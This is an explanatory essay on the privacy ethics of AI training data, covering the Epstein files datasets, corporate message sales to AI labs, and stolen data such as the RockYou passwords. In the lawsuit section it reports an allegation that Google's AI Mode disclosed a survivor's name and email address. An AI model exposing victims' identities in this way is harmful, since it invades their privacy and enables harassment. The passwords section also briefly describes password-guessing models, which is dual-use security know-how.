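Files about Jeffrey Epstein became an AI dataset within four days of their release, whereas the Enron emails had been public for well over a decade before researchers began training language models on them. Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, abused girls and young women for decades and died in federal custody in August 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. The files contain his correspondence with powerful people and the names, statements and photographs of his victims.

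### Three releases

In *Oversight Committee Releases Additional Epstein Estate Documents* (2025), the House Oversight Committee announced on 12 November that it had published 20,000 pages from Epstein's estate. A spokesperson had said the committee would publish them once it had dealt with information identifying victims, according to ABC7 News' *House Democrats release new Epstein emails referencing Trump*. The estate could hand over Epstein's papers, but it couldn't consent for the people who wrote to him or whom he wrote about.

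A week later President Trump signed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its unclassified records on Epstein. The Act forbids withholding a record because it would embarrass someone, but it lets the department withhold or redact victims' personal information. On the deadline, 19 December, the Deputy Attorney General, Todd Blanche (2025), told Congress that the department was releasing hundreds of thousands of pages. The largest release came on 30 January 2026. According to the Department of Justice, it contained over 3 million pages, 2,000 videos and 180,000 images, and brought the total to nearly 3.5 million pages.

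An unnamed source also leaked about 18,700 emails and 2,200 attachments from one of Epstein's accounts to Distributed Denial of Secrets (DDoSecrets), a group that archives leaked data. In a description reproduced by beSpacific, the group said it was limiting access to verified journalists and researchers while it worked out what it could publish without endangering victims whose identities were not yet public. On 26 November 2025 it publicly released 13,010 of the emails.

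### What the Justice Department failed to redact

More than 500 lawyers and other reviewers worked on the January release. A court had ordered the US attorney in Manhattan to certify that the release would not expose victims. Two lawyers for victims said they had given the Justice Department a list of 350 names on 4 December, according to the press report *DOJ released Epstein files with dozens of nudes and victims' names*.

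The release nevertheless included nude photographs, victims' names and faces, and bank account and social security numbers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The latest Epstein files are rife with uncensored photos and victims' names* (2026) describes a review by the Associated Press and other news organisations that found many redactions careless or missing. One document showed unredacted photographs of 21 survivors, according to CBS News. OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) reports Blanche's false announcement that "we redacted every woman depicted in any image or video" except Ghislaine Maxwell, Epstein's convicted accomplice.

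Lawyers told a New York judge that the errors had turned the lives of nearly 100 victims "upside down", according to the Associated Press' *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (2026). Survivors have since reported threats, and strangers have accused some of them of conspiring with Epstein.

The department admitted human and technical errors in a letter to the court on 5 February. It also said that about 7,000 of the documents people had flagged contained identifiers it hadn't known about, or first names, nicknames, misspellings and initials. This is a reasonable defence for some of the failures, since a search for 350 full names won't find a nickname, but it doesn't explain the nude photographs or the social security numbers.

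The department also told reporters that the problem affected 0.1% of released pages, according to a CNN report carried by KION. That would still be about 3,500 pages, and one page is enough to identify someone.

Victims and their lawyers had to find and report the mistakes, much as Enron's employees did after FERC published their emails. The department promised to take down flagged documents and repost redacted versions within 24 to 36 hours, according to NOTUS's *DOJ Takes Down Thousands of Epstein Documents for Victims' Safety, Bondi Says*. Many files stayed offline much longer, and by late February CBS News counted more than 47,000 missing files, about 65,500 pages. A spokesperson quoted by Salon (2026) said the department had not deleted anything and would restore the files after redacting them. The department later began restoring them and told the Washington Examiner that it had pulled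 the batch after people found unredacted nudity, some of it apparently commercial pornography.

*DOJ Document Removal Audit* (2026), by volunteers who run a searchable copy of the files, gives a higher estimate. Between 18 and 20 February, the volunteers checked nearly all of the 1.38 million documents on the department's website. They first counted 78,234 missing files, but the site's age check had made thousands of available files look missing. After correcting for this and checking a random sample of 500 with an automated browser, they estimated that about 64,000 were missing. The department may have restored some before CBS News did its count.

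The clean-up was also incomplete. The German broadcaster DW later found a transcript in which the Department of Justice had redacted a victim's name everywhere except on the last page, where a lawyer thanked her by name. In May 2026, the department still warned on its *Epstein Library* website that the site might contain personal information, and asked the public to report it by email.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jane Doe 1 v. United States of America*, Judge Paul Engelmayer, who had presided over Maxwell's case, demanded an update but said he had jurisdiction over only a small part of the released material. Judge Richard Berman, who had handled Epstein's case, held hearings and directed the government to correct its errors.

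People who were neither victims nor powerful got even less protection. The department told its reviewers to redact only to protect victims and their families, although the notice on its website also mentions "other private individuals". If Martin's email about Joan's MS had been in the files, a reviewer following the instructions would have left it unredacted. The department also published what members of the public had sent to the FBI, including material it thought might be fake.

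DDoSecrets was more cautious at the start, restricting access before it had finished checking its documents, while the department published first and corrected its mistakes afterwards. The comparison is a little unfair because DDoSecrets had far fewer documents and no legal deadline. But the department was already six weeks past its deadline when it published the January files, so the deadline is a poor excuse for publishing them before they were ready. It could have released the records about prosecutors' decisions and held back photographs and victim interviews until someone had rechecked them.

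The leak archive doesn't set a good example on consent either. DDoSecrets decided for itself who counted as a journalist or researcher, and it made most of the emails public three days after listing the collection. Its description doesn't explain how it checked them. Victims had no formal say in its decisions, whereas the department at least had to answer to Congress and the courts.

### Datasets within days

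On 16 November 2025, four days after the House release, someone posted the text to r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run language models on their own computers. The date comes from theelderemo's later copy, *Epstein Files*. The original dataset, *EPSTEIN_FILES_20K*, combined more than 25,000 text files into a single table. Its creator ran text-recognition software on about 20,000 page images and redacted nothing beyond what was already redacted in the House files.

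A dataset on Hugging Face usually comes with a card, a page describing its contents and intended uses. A copy of this dataset's card survives in *U.S. House Oversight Epstein Estate Documents* (2025). The creator intended the files for systems that search them and have a language model answer questions from the results. The card rules out using the files for harassment, attempts to undo redactions, or fine-tuning.

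The person who reposted the dataset in December promised to take it down if the original creator or "relevant rights holders" asked. That phrase seems to refer to copyright holders. A victim who had written to Epstein might qualify because she owns the copyright in her message, but a victim he had only written about probably wouldn't.

Other versions soon followed. *Epstein Email Messages Dataset* (Beerten, 2025) contains 4,272 emails extracted from the House images, and Beerten also built a website that displays them like text messages. For *Epstein Email Threads Dataset*, notesbymuneeb used language models to sort the House emails into 5,082 conversations. *FULL_EPSTEIN_INDEX* (theelderemo), made after the Justice Department's first releases, combines the House documents with files from the department and the FBI. The largest of these collections, *Epstein DOJ Document Archive v2* (kabasshouse),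 has 1.42 million documents and an index of 10.6 million names, places, dates and other details.

| Card | Redactions | Fine-tuning | Consent of people in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original House dataset | Users must not undo them | Not an intended use | Not mentioned |
| Beerten | Users must not get around them | Not intended for personal communications | Not mentioned |
| theelderemo, combined index | Users must respect them | Prohibited | Not mentioned |
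| kabasshouse | Includes text recovered from redacted pages | No rule | Not mentioned |

The restrictions on fine-tuning are better than nothing, but the only reason given for any of them has little to do with privacy. That reason, which theelderemo gives in the combined index, is that a model might invent claims about sensitive legal matters. Beerten warns users that the emails contain private individuals' contact details and asks them not to fine-tune on personal communications, but also lists "text-generation" among the dataset's uses. A developer looking for chatbot training data could find the dataset through that label.

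Nothing in these cards enforces the restrictions. Anyone can download the files, and the creators have no practical way to find out what people do with them. The restrictions also don't bind someone who makes a new dataset from the original House or Justice Department files.

### Redactions that did not reach the copies

The department's removals do not seem to have affected kabasshouse's collection. Almost all the missing files belonged to a group of FBI and prosecution records that the department called Data Set 9. In their audit, the volunteers listed 531,284 documents in the original group. In February, before the final correction for false alarms, they found that 65,778 appeared to be missing. The card for kabasshouse's collection still lists 531,279. The count doesn't prove that every withdrawn page is there in readable form, but kabasshouse mentions no removals or new redactions.

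The collection undoes some of the department's work by including 37,870 records of text that machine-learning software recovered from redacted pages. Some of this text may be harmless or wrong, but the card doesn't indicate whether anyone checked it for victims' names. The collection's licence lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, as long as they give credit.

The audit's volunteers were more careful. They kept the text of documents the department had withdrawn, but removed 2,099 names, phone numbers and other details of victims from about 1,400 pages. They argue that the department should have done the same instead of taking down whole documents. This is a good argument, though nobody outside the project seems to have checked how many details the volunteers missed.

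The volunteers also found that 20,276 files still on the department's site had become smaller, which could reflect later redactions or just compression. A dataset made before those changes would still have the older text. As with Enron, anyone who compares the old and new versions can see what the department decided to hide.

### A model that imitates Epstein

On 8 February 2026, nine days after the largest release, a user called ortegaalfredo published a chatbot named MechaEpstein-8000. The date comes from *MechaEpstein-8000* (2026), by the hosting company Featherless. The user made the chatbot by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Epstein's emails. The chatbot can run on an ordinary home computer.

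The model card for *MechaEpstein-8000-GGUF*, by ortegaalfredo, is mostly installation instructions, with a two-sentence description and a tip for stopping the model from repeating itself. According to ortegaalfredo, the model is meant to simulate Epstein's "persona", not to work as a database, and it "will naturally deny any wrongdoing" because a billionaire in his place would do the same.

The card doesn't identify the emails ortegaalfredo used or mention victims, consent or redaction. If the emails came from one of the House datasets, ortegaalfredo ignored its creator's request not to fine-tune on it, but no such request applied if they came straight from the Justice Department.

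It's also unclear how much of the correspondence the model can reproduce. A developer who wants a chatbot to imitate someone's replies will often also train it on the messages that person was answering, which other people wrote. The model might memorise names or addresses that appear often, as models trained on the Enron emails did. But ortegaalfredo reports no extraction test, and small models also invent email addresses that look real. A user would have trouble telling a leaked detail from an invented one, and either could lead to a real person getting unwanted messages.

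The model may have few users. One copy of its model card shows 74 downloads in a month, though that covers only one version on one site. Even a harmless joke model would have almost no public value, because its answers are not evidence of anything Epstein did or thought. The joke also didn't require real correspondence, and a chatbot that denies his crimes in his own style is likely to be cruel to the people he abused.

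### The case against Google and xAI

For survivors, an ordinary search tool may do more damage than an obscure chatbot. In March 2026 one survivor sued the United States and Google on behalf of about 100 others. Her *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Damages* (2026) concerns AI Mode, a Google feature that runs several web searches and writes an answer from the results. When someone asked whether her name appeared in the files, AI Mode allegedly confirmed that it did and showed her full email address and a link to email her. It cited the released documents and Jmail, a website that displays Epstein's emails in a searchable inbox.

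She says she and her lawyers asked Google several times in February and March to remove the material, giving it specific web addresses, but that the answers continued. Her lawyers say ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity gave no information about victims in similar tests. If that is right, Google could have prevented the answers too. The complaint doesn't give the number of tests, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

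AI Mode's answer seems to have come from a web search, not from anything the model had memorised. This is much easier to fix than a leak from training data, because Google could block the pages or the survivor's email address without retraining a model.

She also alleges that the department consulted no victims before the release. The department says it "coordinated closely with victims and their lawyers" on redactions, and the lawyers' list of 350 names shows some contact. But helping the department find names to remove does not amount to consenting to their publication, and the list makes the failure to remove them harder to excuse. Her allegation that officials may have exposed survivors to punish them for speaking out is much weaker. She infers the motive largely from the rushed release and the government's failure to make companies take down copies, and carelessness could explain both.

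In June four more survivors joined the case, and the plaintiffs added xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, as a defendant. They accuse Google and xAI of invading their privacy and of negligence, among other things. Both companies and the government asked the court to dismiss the claims against them. On 28 September Judge Virginia DeMarchi allowed the plaintiffs to keep seeking evidence from the government, but paused their requests to Google and xAI because she could decide the companies' motion to dismiss from the written claims alone.

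The plaintiffs filed a new complaint on 13 November, so the judge denied the companies' motion as moot the same day, without ruling on their arguments. The companies are free to file another. A hearing on whether the survivors can sue as a group is scheduled for September 2027, more than a year and a half after the names began circulating.

### The public interest in the files

There were strong reasons to publish much of the archive. The public has an interest in knowing how prosecutors handled Epstein and which influential people stayed close to him. Some survivors had campaigned for the release, but they had asked for files that exposed Epstein and his associates, under a law that protected victims' identities. Their support doesn't cover a release that exposed survivors, and they couldn't consent for victims who had never told anyone what happened to them.

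Copies also make it harder for the government to remove embarrassing records quietly. NPR's *Justice Department withheld and removed some Epstein files related to Trump* compared the original January dataset with the department's website and identified files that had disappeared. In their audit, the volunteers found that the missing files included a 476-page FBI file on Epstein's death and logs from the jail where he died, and they argue that the department had no lawful reason to remove them. The logs name other prisoners, whom the volunteers do not count as victims under the Act. Those prisoners didn't agree to publication either, but the department could have redacted their names and left the rest online.

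AI can help with this kind of scrutiny. The Economist analysed 1.4 million of the emails and had a language model score them on an "alarm index" to find the most troubling conversations, according to FlowingData's *Jeffrey Epstein's network via 1.4m emails* (2026). A reporter can then read the emails and check whether the model was right. Unlike an imitation of Epstein, this use serves the purpose of the release, and it doesn't require victims' names to be visible to everyone.

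Many of Epstein's victims had lawyers, who were already sending the department lists of documents to remove, and the dataset creators could have asked those lawyers to report problems to them too. People who reused old company archives didn't have that option, because many of the Enron employees and tobacco job applicants would have been hard to trace. When the department withdrew a file, the dataset creators could also have hidden their copy until someone had checked it for victims' details, then restored it if it had none. That would have given reporters access to the jail logs once they had been checked, without leaving survivors' phone numbers online in the meantime.

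## Company messages and files sold or handed over for training

The Enron, tobacco and Epstein files mostly became public because a regulator, a court settlement or an act of Congress required it. When a company instead licenses or sells its own files, somebody with a recognised claim to them has agreed. Most of the known sellers have failed or are closing down. Their founders, owners or creditors decide, often after the people who wrote the messages have left.

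### An archive under licence

The emails of a defunct technology company known as "Avocado" are an early example. *Avocado Research Email Collection* (Oard, Webber and colleagues, 2015) describes messages and attachments from 279 accounts. Most belonged to employees, and the rest were shared or automatic accounts, such as one for a conference room. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data to researchers, was still awarding copies in 2025.

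Sherwood Partners agreed to this. The firm winds down failed companies and had come to own the emails. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Avocado Collection End User Agreement*, Sherwood made them available for research and technology development "for the public good". Neither the agreement nor the catalogue entry mentions consent from the employees or from outsiders who wrote to them.

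Users accept much stricter conditions than anyone attached to the Enron emails:

- They may not pass the emails on or give anyone else access to them.
- They may not publish any part of a message, however short, though they may print invented examples.
- They may not name the company, even in private, or speculate about who invested in it.
- They may not put work derived from the emails on a server that outsiders can reach.
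- They must get whatever approval their own institution requires for research on human subjects.

These rules would protect Joan far better than FERC's release did. A researcher could read Martin's email but could not quote it in a paper or post it online. But keeping the company's name secret makes it hard for former employees to find out that researchers have their mail, so they are unlikely to object. Even if they did object, the agreement gives them no rights. If a user breaks the terms, only Sherwood and the consortium can order the user to stop and destroy the copies.

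Avocado is one of the datasets in LaMP, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can adapt its writing to a particular person. In the email task, the model has to write the subject line that the sender would have chosen. *Step-Back Profiling* (2024) gives the model a short profile of the sender, with keywords and topics the sender cares about. In a related benchmark, *LongLaMP* (2024), the model gets the subject, the first 20% to 30% of an email and some of the sender's earlier messages, and has to write the rest. *LongLaMP* uses Avocado partly because the emails are private, so models probably haven't seen them in pre-training and can't score well by reciting them.

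That is a good scientific reason, but it means the emails are valuable for testing because they were never public. *CoGenesis* (2024) keeps only the emails that best match the sender's usual subjects and style. A benchmark like this measures what makes a person's writing recognisable, and deleting every name would leave much of that intact.

The Avocado agreement predates chatbots, and its terms are hard to apply to them. It permits machine learning but doesn't specify whether a researcher may send the emails to a model on another company's servers, which on a strict reading gives outsiders access. The rule about derived work seems to prevent anyone from publishing a model fine-tuned on the emails, though the rule doesn't mention models.

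### Prices for a company's files

Sherwood licensed Avocado for research. AI developers began seeking company records on a commercial scale in 2025, and several businesses now help failed startups sell to them. One of them, SimpleClosure, handles the paperwork of shutting a company down. In April 2026 it launched Asset Hub, where founders can sell their code and "workspace data", such as documents, emails and Slack messages.

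Forbes investigated the trade that month and reported that SimpleClosure had processed nearly 100 deals in a year, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*. Heise online's *Lucrative internal data* notes that companies in healthcare and finance got particularly large sums. Their files are likely to contain some of the most sensitive information about customers.

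One seller, the transcription company cielo24, sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and work tickets, according to Forbes. SimpleClosure's own account of the sale doesn't mention these. It describes labelled speech data that cielo24 had built up while transcribing recordings for universities and media organisations. The accounts may both be right, but if the price was mainly for the speech data, it is poor evidence of what the Slack messages were worth. The speech data probably includes the voices of lecturers and others who never worked for cielo24.

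Companies that are still in business get offers too. In June 2026 the startup Warmly announced that HubSpot was buying it. Eight days later Mercor, a training data supplier that has had a breach itself, asked for Warmly's Slack chats, code records, files and meeting transcripts, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026). Warmly's chief executive refused this and several similar offers. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes unsolicited pitches that other brokers have sent to companies. MIT Technology Review interviewed Keelan Miskell, who had closed a cryptocurrency startup and sold its records through SimpleClosure, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

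| Deal or offer | Material | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical SimpleClosure deal | Code, messages and other records | $10,000 to $100,000 | Gizmodo |
| Miskell's startup | Code | About $25,000 | Newsroom America |
| Miskell's startup | Files and messages from Google, Notion, Figma and Slack | Probably about $15,000, not yet paid | Newsroom America |
| cielo24 | "Data assets" | "Mid-six figures" | SimpleClosure |
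| Warmly (refused) | Messages, code, files and meeting transcripts | Up to $300,000 | 财联社 |
| Brokers' pitches | Messages, documents and sometimes call transcripts | $350,000 to $1.8 million | Newsroom America |

The figures in the last two rows are offers, and a broker's pitch is advertising, so they may overstate what sellers get. Other signs still point to rapid growth. Protege, which helps companies prepare their data for sale, handled at least $100 million of deals in the first part of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

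### How many of the sales included messages

In its launch announcement, SimpleClosure reported nearly 100 "participating companies" and a success rate of just over 20% for sales of code. If that rate applies to all the participants, only about 20 had sold their code. The headlines in April were about Slack messages and emails, but the figure of nearly 100 is not a count of message sales.

The announcement gives no figure for workspace data, which was still in a trial phase. In a post about the launch, SimpleClosure's chief executive, Dori Yona, wrote that the company was "actively developing a path" for founders to sell such data through a SimpleClosure product that respected privacy. Some companies had probably sold messages before then, as Forbes said cielo24 had, but the published figures don't show how many.

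The reported sums don't show how many deals there were either. Landymore reports in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* that the deals had recovered over $1 million. Spread over 100 deals, $1 million is $10,000 each, the bottom of the reported range. Spread over 20, it is a more plausible $50,000. But SimpleClosure wrote "millions" in its announcement, which would fit more sales.

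By October, Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals, and Yona said that 47% of SimpleClosure's deals included code or data. That figure still combines code and data. Miskell's sale is better evidence because workspace data was priced separately, but it is a single case.

### Simulated workplaces

Developers want these records mainly to train agents. An agent meant for office work needs practice, but it can't safely practise on a company's live systems. Developers therefore build simulated workplaces, often called reinforcement-learning gyms, with mailboxes, chat channels and documents. The agent learns there by trial and error, as OpenPipe's Enron assistant did, though that assistant only had to search a mailbox.

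财联社 gives an example that combines records from several company systems. A support ticket records that an employee can't log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, someone emails the solution, and the code history shows what they changed. An AI developer could give an agent the ticket, hide the rest, and check whether the agent's repair works as well as the engineers' did. Public web pages rarely contain the whole sequence.

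The developers also want the clutter of real workplaces. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a simulated business for agents to work in, says accurate tests need this "noise". Surge AI, another data company, buys records for its own training environments. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, says one company's Slack history can be worth more than another's Slack, emails and calendars combined if the conversations are varied and deep enough.

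This is plausible, but MIT Technology Review found that no company had published a test comparing agents trained on real records with agents trained on alternatives. Buyers may have private results, since they keep paying. Without published results, it's hard to say how much worse an agent trained in an invented company would perform. Landymore also wonders whether a bankrupt company's records are good training material. For repairing a login page they probably are, because startups often fail for reasons unrelated to their technical support.

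### What the removal of names leaves behind

SimpleClosure says it cleans every dataset before a buyer gets it. An early version of its *Turn your startup assets into capital* promised that personal data would be "removed before anything transfers". A later version says instead that identifiable information is "de-identified without reducing the value for AI training". SimpleClosure's *For data asset buyers* gives names, addresses and phone numbers as examples of what the company removes.

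The later promise is hard to believe for messages. Messages are valuable largely because they show who asked whom for what, so a seller has good reason to give each person one label and use it throughout the ticket, the chat and the email. Martin's message to Person 2 would then show that Person 3 will miss Thursday's call, that her MS has flared up and that she'll be at home until March. Anyone who had worked with Joan would recognise her, and a stranger could find more clues in Person 3's other messages. The software could also delete the mention of her illness, if it recognised it, and an agent learning to handle contract drafts would lose little.

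Automatic detectors miss simpler things, such as some of the social security numbers in the tobacco documents. SimpleClosure may use better methods, but it gives no error rate.

Some people in the trade have similar worries. Bobby Samuels, Protege's chief executive, warns that if data is badly anonymised, buyers could see what individuals did and a model could leak the information in its output. The warning suits Protege's business, because Samuels sells careful data preparation, but it also admits a risk in sales that Samuels wants to continue. *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, quotes its general counsel, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, who doubts that anonymising can fully solve the problem.

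### Spirit Airlines

The largest known sale shows what workers can achieve if they hear about a sale in time. Spirit Airlines, a US budget carrier, stopped flying in May 2026. In August, Google outbid Mercor for Spirit's data, offering $10 million for about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, 176,000 employee records and other files. The offer came to less than two cents per email or Teams message.

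*Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the flight attendants' union objected to the deal and 121 members of Congress criticised it. Google then agreed to exclude health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. It also promised not to try to identify anyone, and agreed to let an independent assessor, whom the union would help choose, review the de-identified data. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reports that other unions did the same. A bankruptcy judge approved the sale on 17 November.

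The unions did better than anyone who objected to the Enron release. They won their exclusions before the buyer took the files, and the independent review is an improvement on a seller's own assurance. But an employee who disliked the bargain had no reported way to opt out. The exclusions are also easier to apply to a personnel file than to a chat. If one in a thousand of the 600 million messages mentions somebody's health, and the software catches 99% of those, about 6,000 would get through.

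The sale also includes booking and frequent-flyer information, according to *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026). The exclusions Smalley lists concern employees, and passengers had no union to bargain for them.

### Files from earlier jobs

Workers sometimes agree to hand over files that their employers may not have agreed to share. In January 2026 WIRED reported, citing internal documents and presentations, that OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from their current or past jobs. *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes this as a way to test how well OpenAI's systems handle real tasks, while Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that the files are also for training.

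OpenAI asked contractors for the actual documents, spreadsheets, presentations or code, not summaries. Contractors had to pair each one with the request that led to it, such as a manager's instruction. OpenAI told them to remove confidential and personal information first and gave them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help. Storyboard18 reports that lawyers saw a serious risk to intellectual property because the scheme relies on each contractor to recognise what is confidential.

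Contractors give stronger consent than the Avocado employees did, because they know what the files are for and can decline. But they can consent only for themselves. If Carol became a contractor, she might upload contract drafts she had written, along with the email in which Martin asked for them. Her old employer probably owns the drafts, and Martin's email includes Joan's diagnosis. Carol would have to notice the diagnosis and delete it, although she would be earning money from the upload and nobody else involved would be checking.

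A liquidator can sell messages without asking the people who wrote them, while a contractor can upload files without asking their owner. Neither has to ask the people described in the messages or files.

### What ownership covers

Sellers rely on the idea that a company may sell or give away what it owns. This has some merit, because the company paid its staff to write the messages, it usually holds the copyright, and staff know that it runs the system. A failed company also owes people money, and it normally sells its assets to repay some of it.

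But owning a message gives the company authority only over copying the text, not over everything the text reveals. A medical practice may own the paper in its filing cabinets, but that doesn't entitle it to sell its patients' diagnoses. The freight company could reasonably let a buyer copy Martin's request for the contract drafts, but Joan's illness was never part of its business and reached its server only because Martin mentioned it.

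Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, made a similar objection to Forbes about office chat: "It's not generic data. It's identifiable people." He added that workers now depend on tools like Slack, which leaves them little choice about using them. Landymore compares the sales to recording every conversation in an office and selling the tapes. The comparison is slightly unfair because people know that Slack keeps their messages, but that doesn't mean they expect those messages to be sold.

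SimpleClosure didn't immediately reply to Gizmodo, but its general answer is that it removes identifying details. By doing so, it accepts much of Rotenberg's point, because a seller who thought ownership was enough would have less reason to remove them. Perfect removal would answer most of the privacy objection. Staff might still object that a buyer was using their skill to build a product that could replace them, and that they got nothing in return. According to MIT Technology Review, the proceeds usually go to senior creditors and investors. Yona calls Asset Hub "a win for everyone involved" and lists founders, investors and buyers, but not staff.

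The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa argues that employers should get workers' express consent before selling their data. Mary Fosse, a legislator in Washington state, would go further with a bill that covers even de-identified records. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes her complaint that employers can treat workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal". Ajunwa's proposal would at least let Martin refuse. It would do less for Joan if only Martin were asked for consent to sell his email, and little for Carol, who never worked at the freight company but whose messages to Martin are on its server.

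When a dissolved company's files are sold, people also have nobody obvious to complain to. While the freight company was trading, Joan could have asked it to delete the message. After it has dissolved, she would have to find out who bought the files, and SimpleClosure describes its buyers only in general terms, such as AI labs and builders of training environments.

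## Stolen data in AI research

Hackers and leakers publish archives without the agreement of the owner or anyone else. But security researchers have used stolen data for years, and some have trained language models on it. They most often use a list of passwords that hackers stole from a games website in 2009.

### The RockYou passwords

RockYou's website let people play games and make slide shows from their photos. Hackers gained access to the personal information of 32 million users, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. To save a slide show, users had to enter their email address and the password for that email account, so the theft probably exposed many people's private mail. The agency also alleged that RockYou had knowingly collected the email addresses and passwords of about 179,000 children without their parents' consent. In 2012 RockYou agreed to pay $250,000 and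 delete the children's information, without admitting it had broken the law. The settlement did not remove the copies already in circulation, and Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, still had a version of the password list in 2026.

In *PassGPT* (2023), Rando, Perez-Cruz and Hitaj trained a language model on leaked passwords, including RockYou's. The model predicts the next character instead of the next word, and learns, for example, that "3" is likely to follow "monkey12". It can then produce new passwords that people might have chosen. PassGPT guessed twice as many previously unseen passwords as earlier methods based on another kind of neural network. Hitaj works at SRI, the institute that repaired the Enron emails. SRI presents this research as a way to reveal the habits that make passwords easy to guess.

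PassGPT was trained only on passwords. *PassGPT+* (Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, which had already learned English from web pages, on 9.5 million RockYou passwords and kept another 2.4 million for testing. With 100 million guesses, the new model found 22.5% of the test passwords, compared with 19.4% for PassGPT. It was also larger and trained for longer, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from GPT-2's earlier training on English. The fine-tuning took 30 hours on a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory, which is within reach of a hobbyist.

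The same model guessed 17.7% of 2.4 million passwords from a 2020 leak, none of which appeared in the RockYou list. So people's password habits had changed fairly little in eleven years.

Anand and colleagues give several reasons for thinking their work is acceptable. Better password guessing helps defenders build password-strength meters and lists of forbidden ones. They tested their model only on passwords that were already readable, so they didn't build tools for cracking encrypted ones, and they plan to release their code under a licence meant for defensive research. They also say they used only datasets that were already public and widely studied, and so created no new means of attack "against any specific user population".

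That last argument applies only to the people in the RockYou list. The model found about 420,000 passwords from the 2020 leak without having trained on any of them, so any risk it creates is mostly to people whose passwords were never in the training data.

### Criminals' chats and extremist platforms

In 2016, hackers broke into nulled.io, a forum for trading hacking tools and stolen data, and took more than 800,000 private messages and the details of 536,064 accounts. Researchers have used leaks like this to map criminal networks and study what the members buy and sell. But people also use these forums to discuss video games and sport, so a private message there isn't necessarily evidence of a crime.

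Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal an organisation's files and demand payment, have had their internal chats leaked too. Messages from the Conti gang were leaked in 2022, after it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and messages from Black Basta followed in 2025. The security company Hudson Rock loaded the Black Basta chats into a version of ChatGPT so that researchers could ask how the gang operated. The result is closer to a search tool than to a model trained on the chats. Gang members have a weak claim to secrecy about their crimes, but their chats can include details of the companies and people they attacked.

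Researchers have a better-documented case for using hacked extremist platforms. *Ethical Conundrums* (Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that searches far-right extremists' online writing for signs that some of them are moving towards violence. The project uses two hacked archives. Iron March was a neo-fascist discussion board with just over 1,500 accounts, and its entire database appeared online in 2019. Gab is a lightly moderated social network, and its hacked archive contains over 40 million posts, some of them private. Distributed Denial of Secrets, the group that also received the leaked Epstein mailbox, gives the full Gab data only to journalists and researchers it has verified.

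The project studies patterns in language and behaviour, and Waldek and colleagues don't describe training a chatbot on the posts. Most AI developers don't publish their training data, so it is unknown how far they have used hacked forums, ransomware chats or extremist platforms in pre-training. Copies of Iron March have been easy to find for years, and a web crawler could have collected one without anybody deciding to include it.

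### The Mercor breach

People who agree to share their data can still lose control of it if it is stolen. Mercor, the company that bid against Google for Spirit Airlines' data, pays doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for clients including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed a security breach in spring 2026. The company said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by malicious code that hackers had planted in LiteLLM, free software for connecting applications to AI models. It also said it had acted promptly to contain the breach and that outside experts were investigating.

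Lapsus$, a gang known for extortion, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and posted samples. The samples included what appeared to be Slack data and internal work tickets, and two videos that seemed to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan attributes this description of the samples to TechCrunch. Mercor didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about the gang's claims.

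The samples therefore probably contained workplace messages, but the reports don't establish whose. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* notes that Mercor's own projects can use Slack, so the messages may have come from its staff and contractors. Mercor reportedly tried to buy other companies' messages after the breach, from Warmly in June and Spirit in August. It may have bought some earlier, but these reports don't show that a purchased archive was among the stolen files.

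Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a data breach, and a class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The article treats the AI companies' training methods as the most closely guarded secrets at stake. Contractors had more personal information at stake, which they had agreed to share with Mercor but not with the hacking group Lapsus$.

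It is also unknown whether anyone has trained a model on the stolen files. A developer who did so would have good reason to hide it. Outsiders could run extraction tests only if they knew what the files contained, and Mercor and the thieves know that best.

The breach also shows a weakness in the terms of data sales. Google promised not to try to identify anyone in Spirit's files, but that promise wouldn't bind a hacker who stole them from Google. Removing Joan's diagnosis before a sale would protect her from both the buyer and anyone who later stole the files.

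### Ethics rules for stolen data

Researchers who use stolen data often do not explain why they think it is acceptable. *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) examines 28 works that used or considered using material from hacks, leaks and accidental disclosures. Its examples range from password lists to the Panama Papers, the files of a law firm that set up offshore companies.

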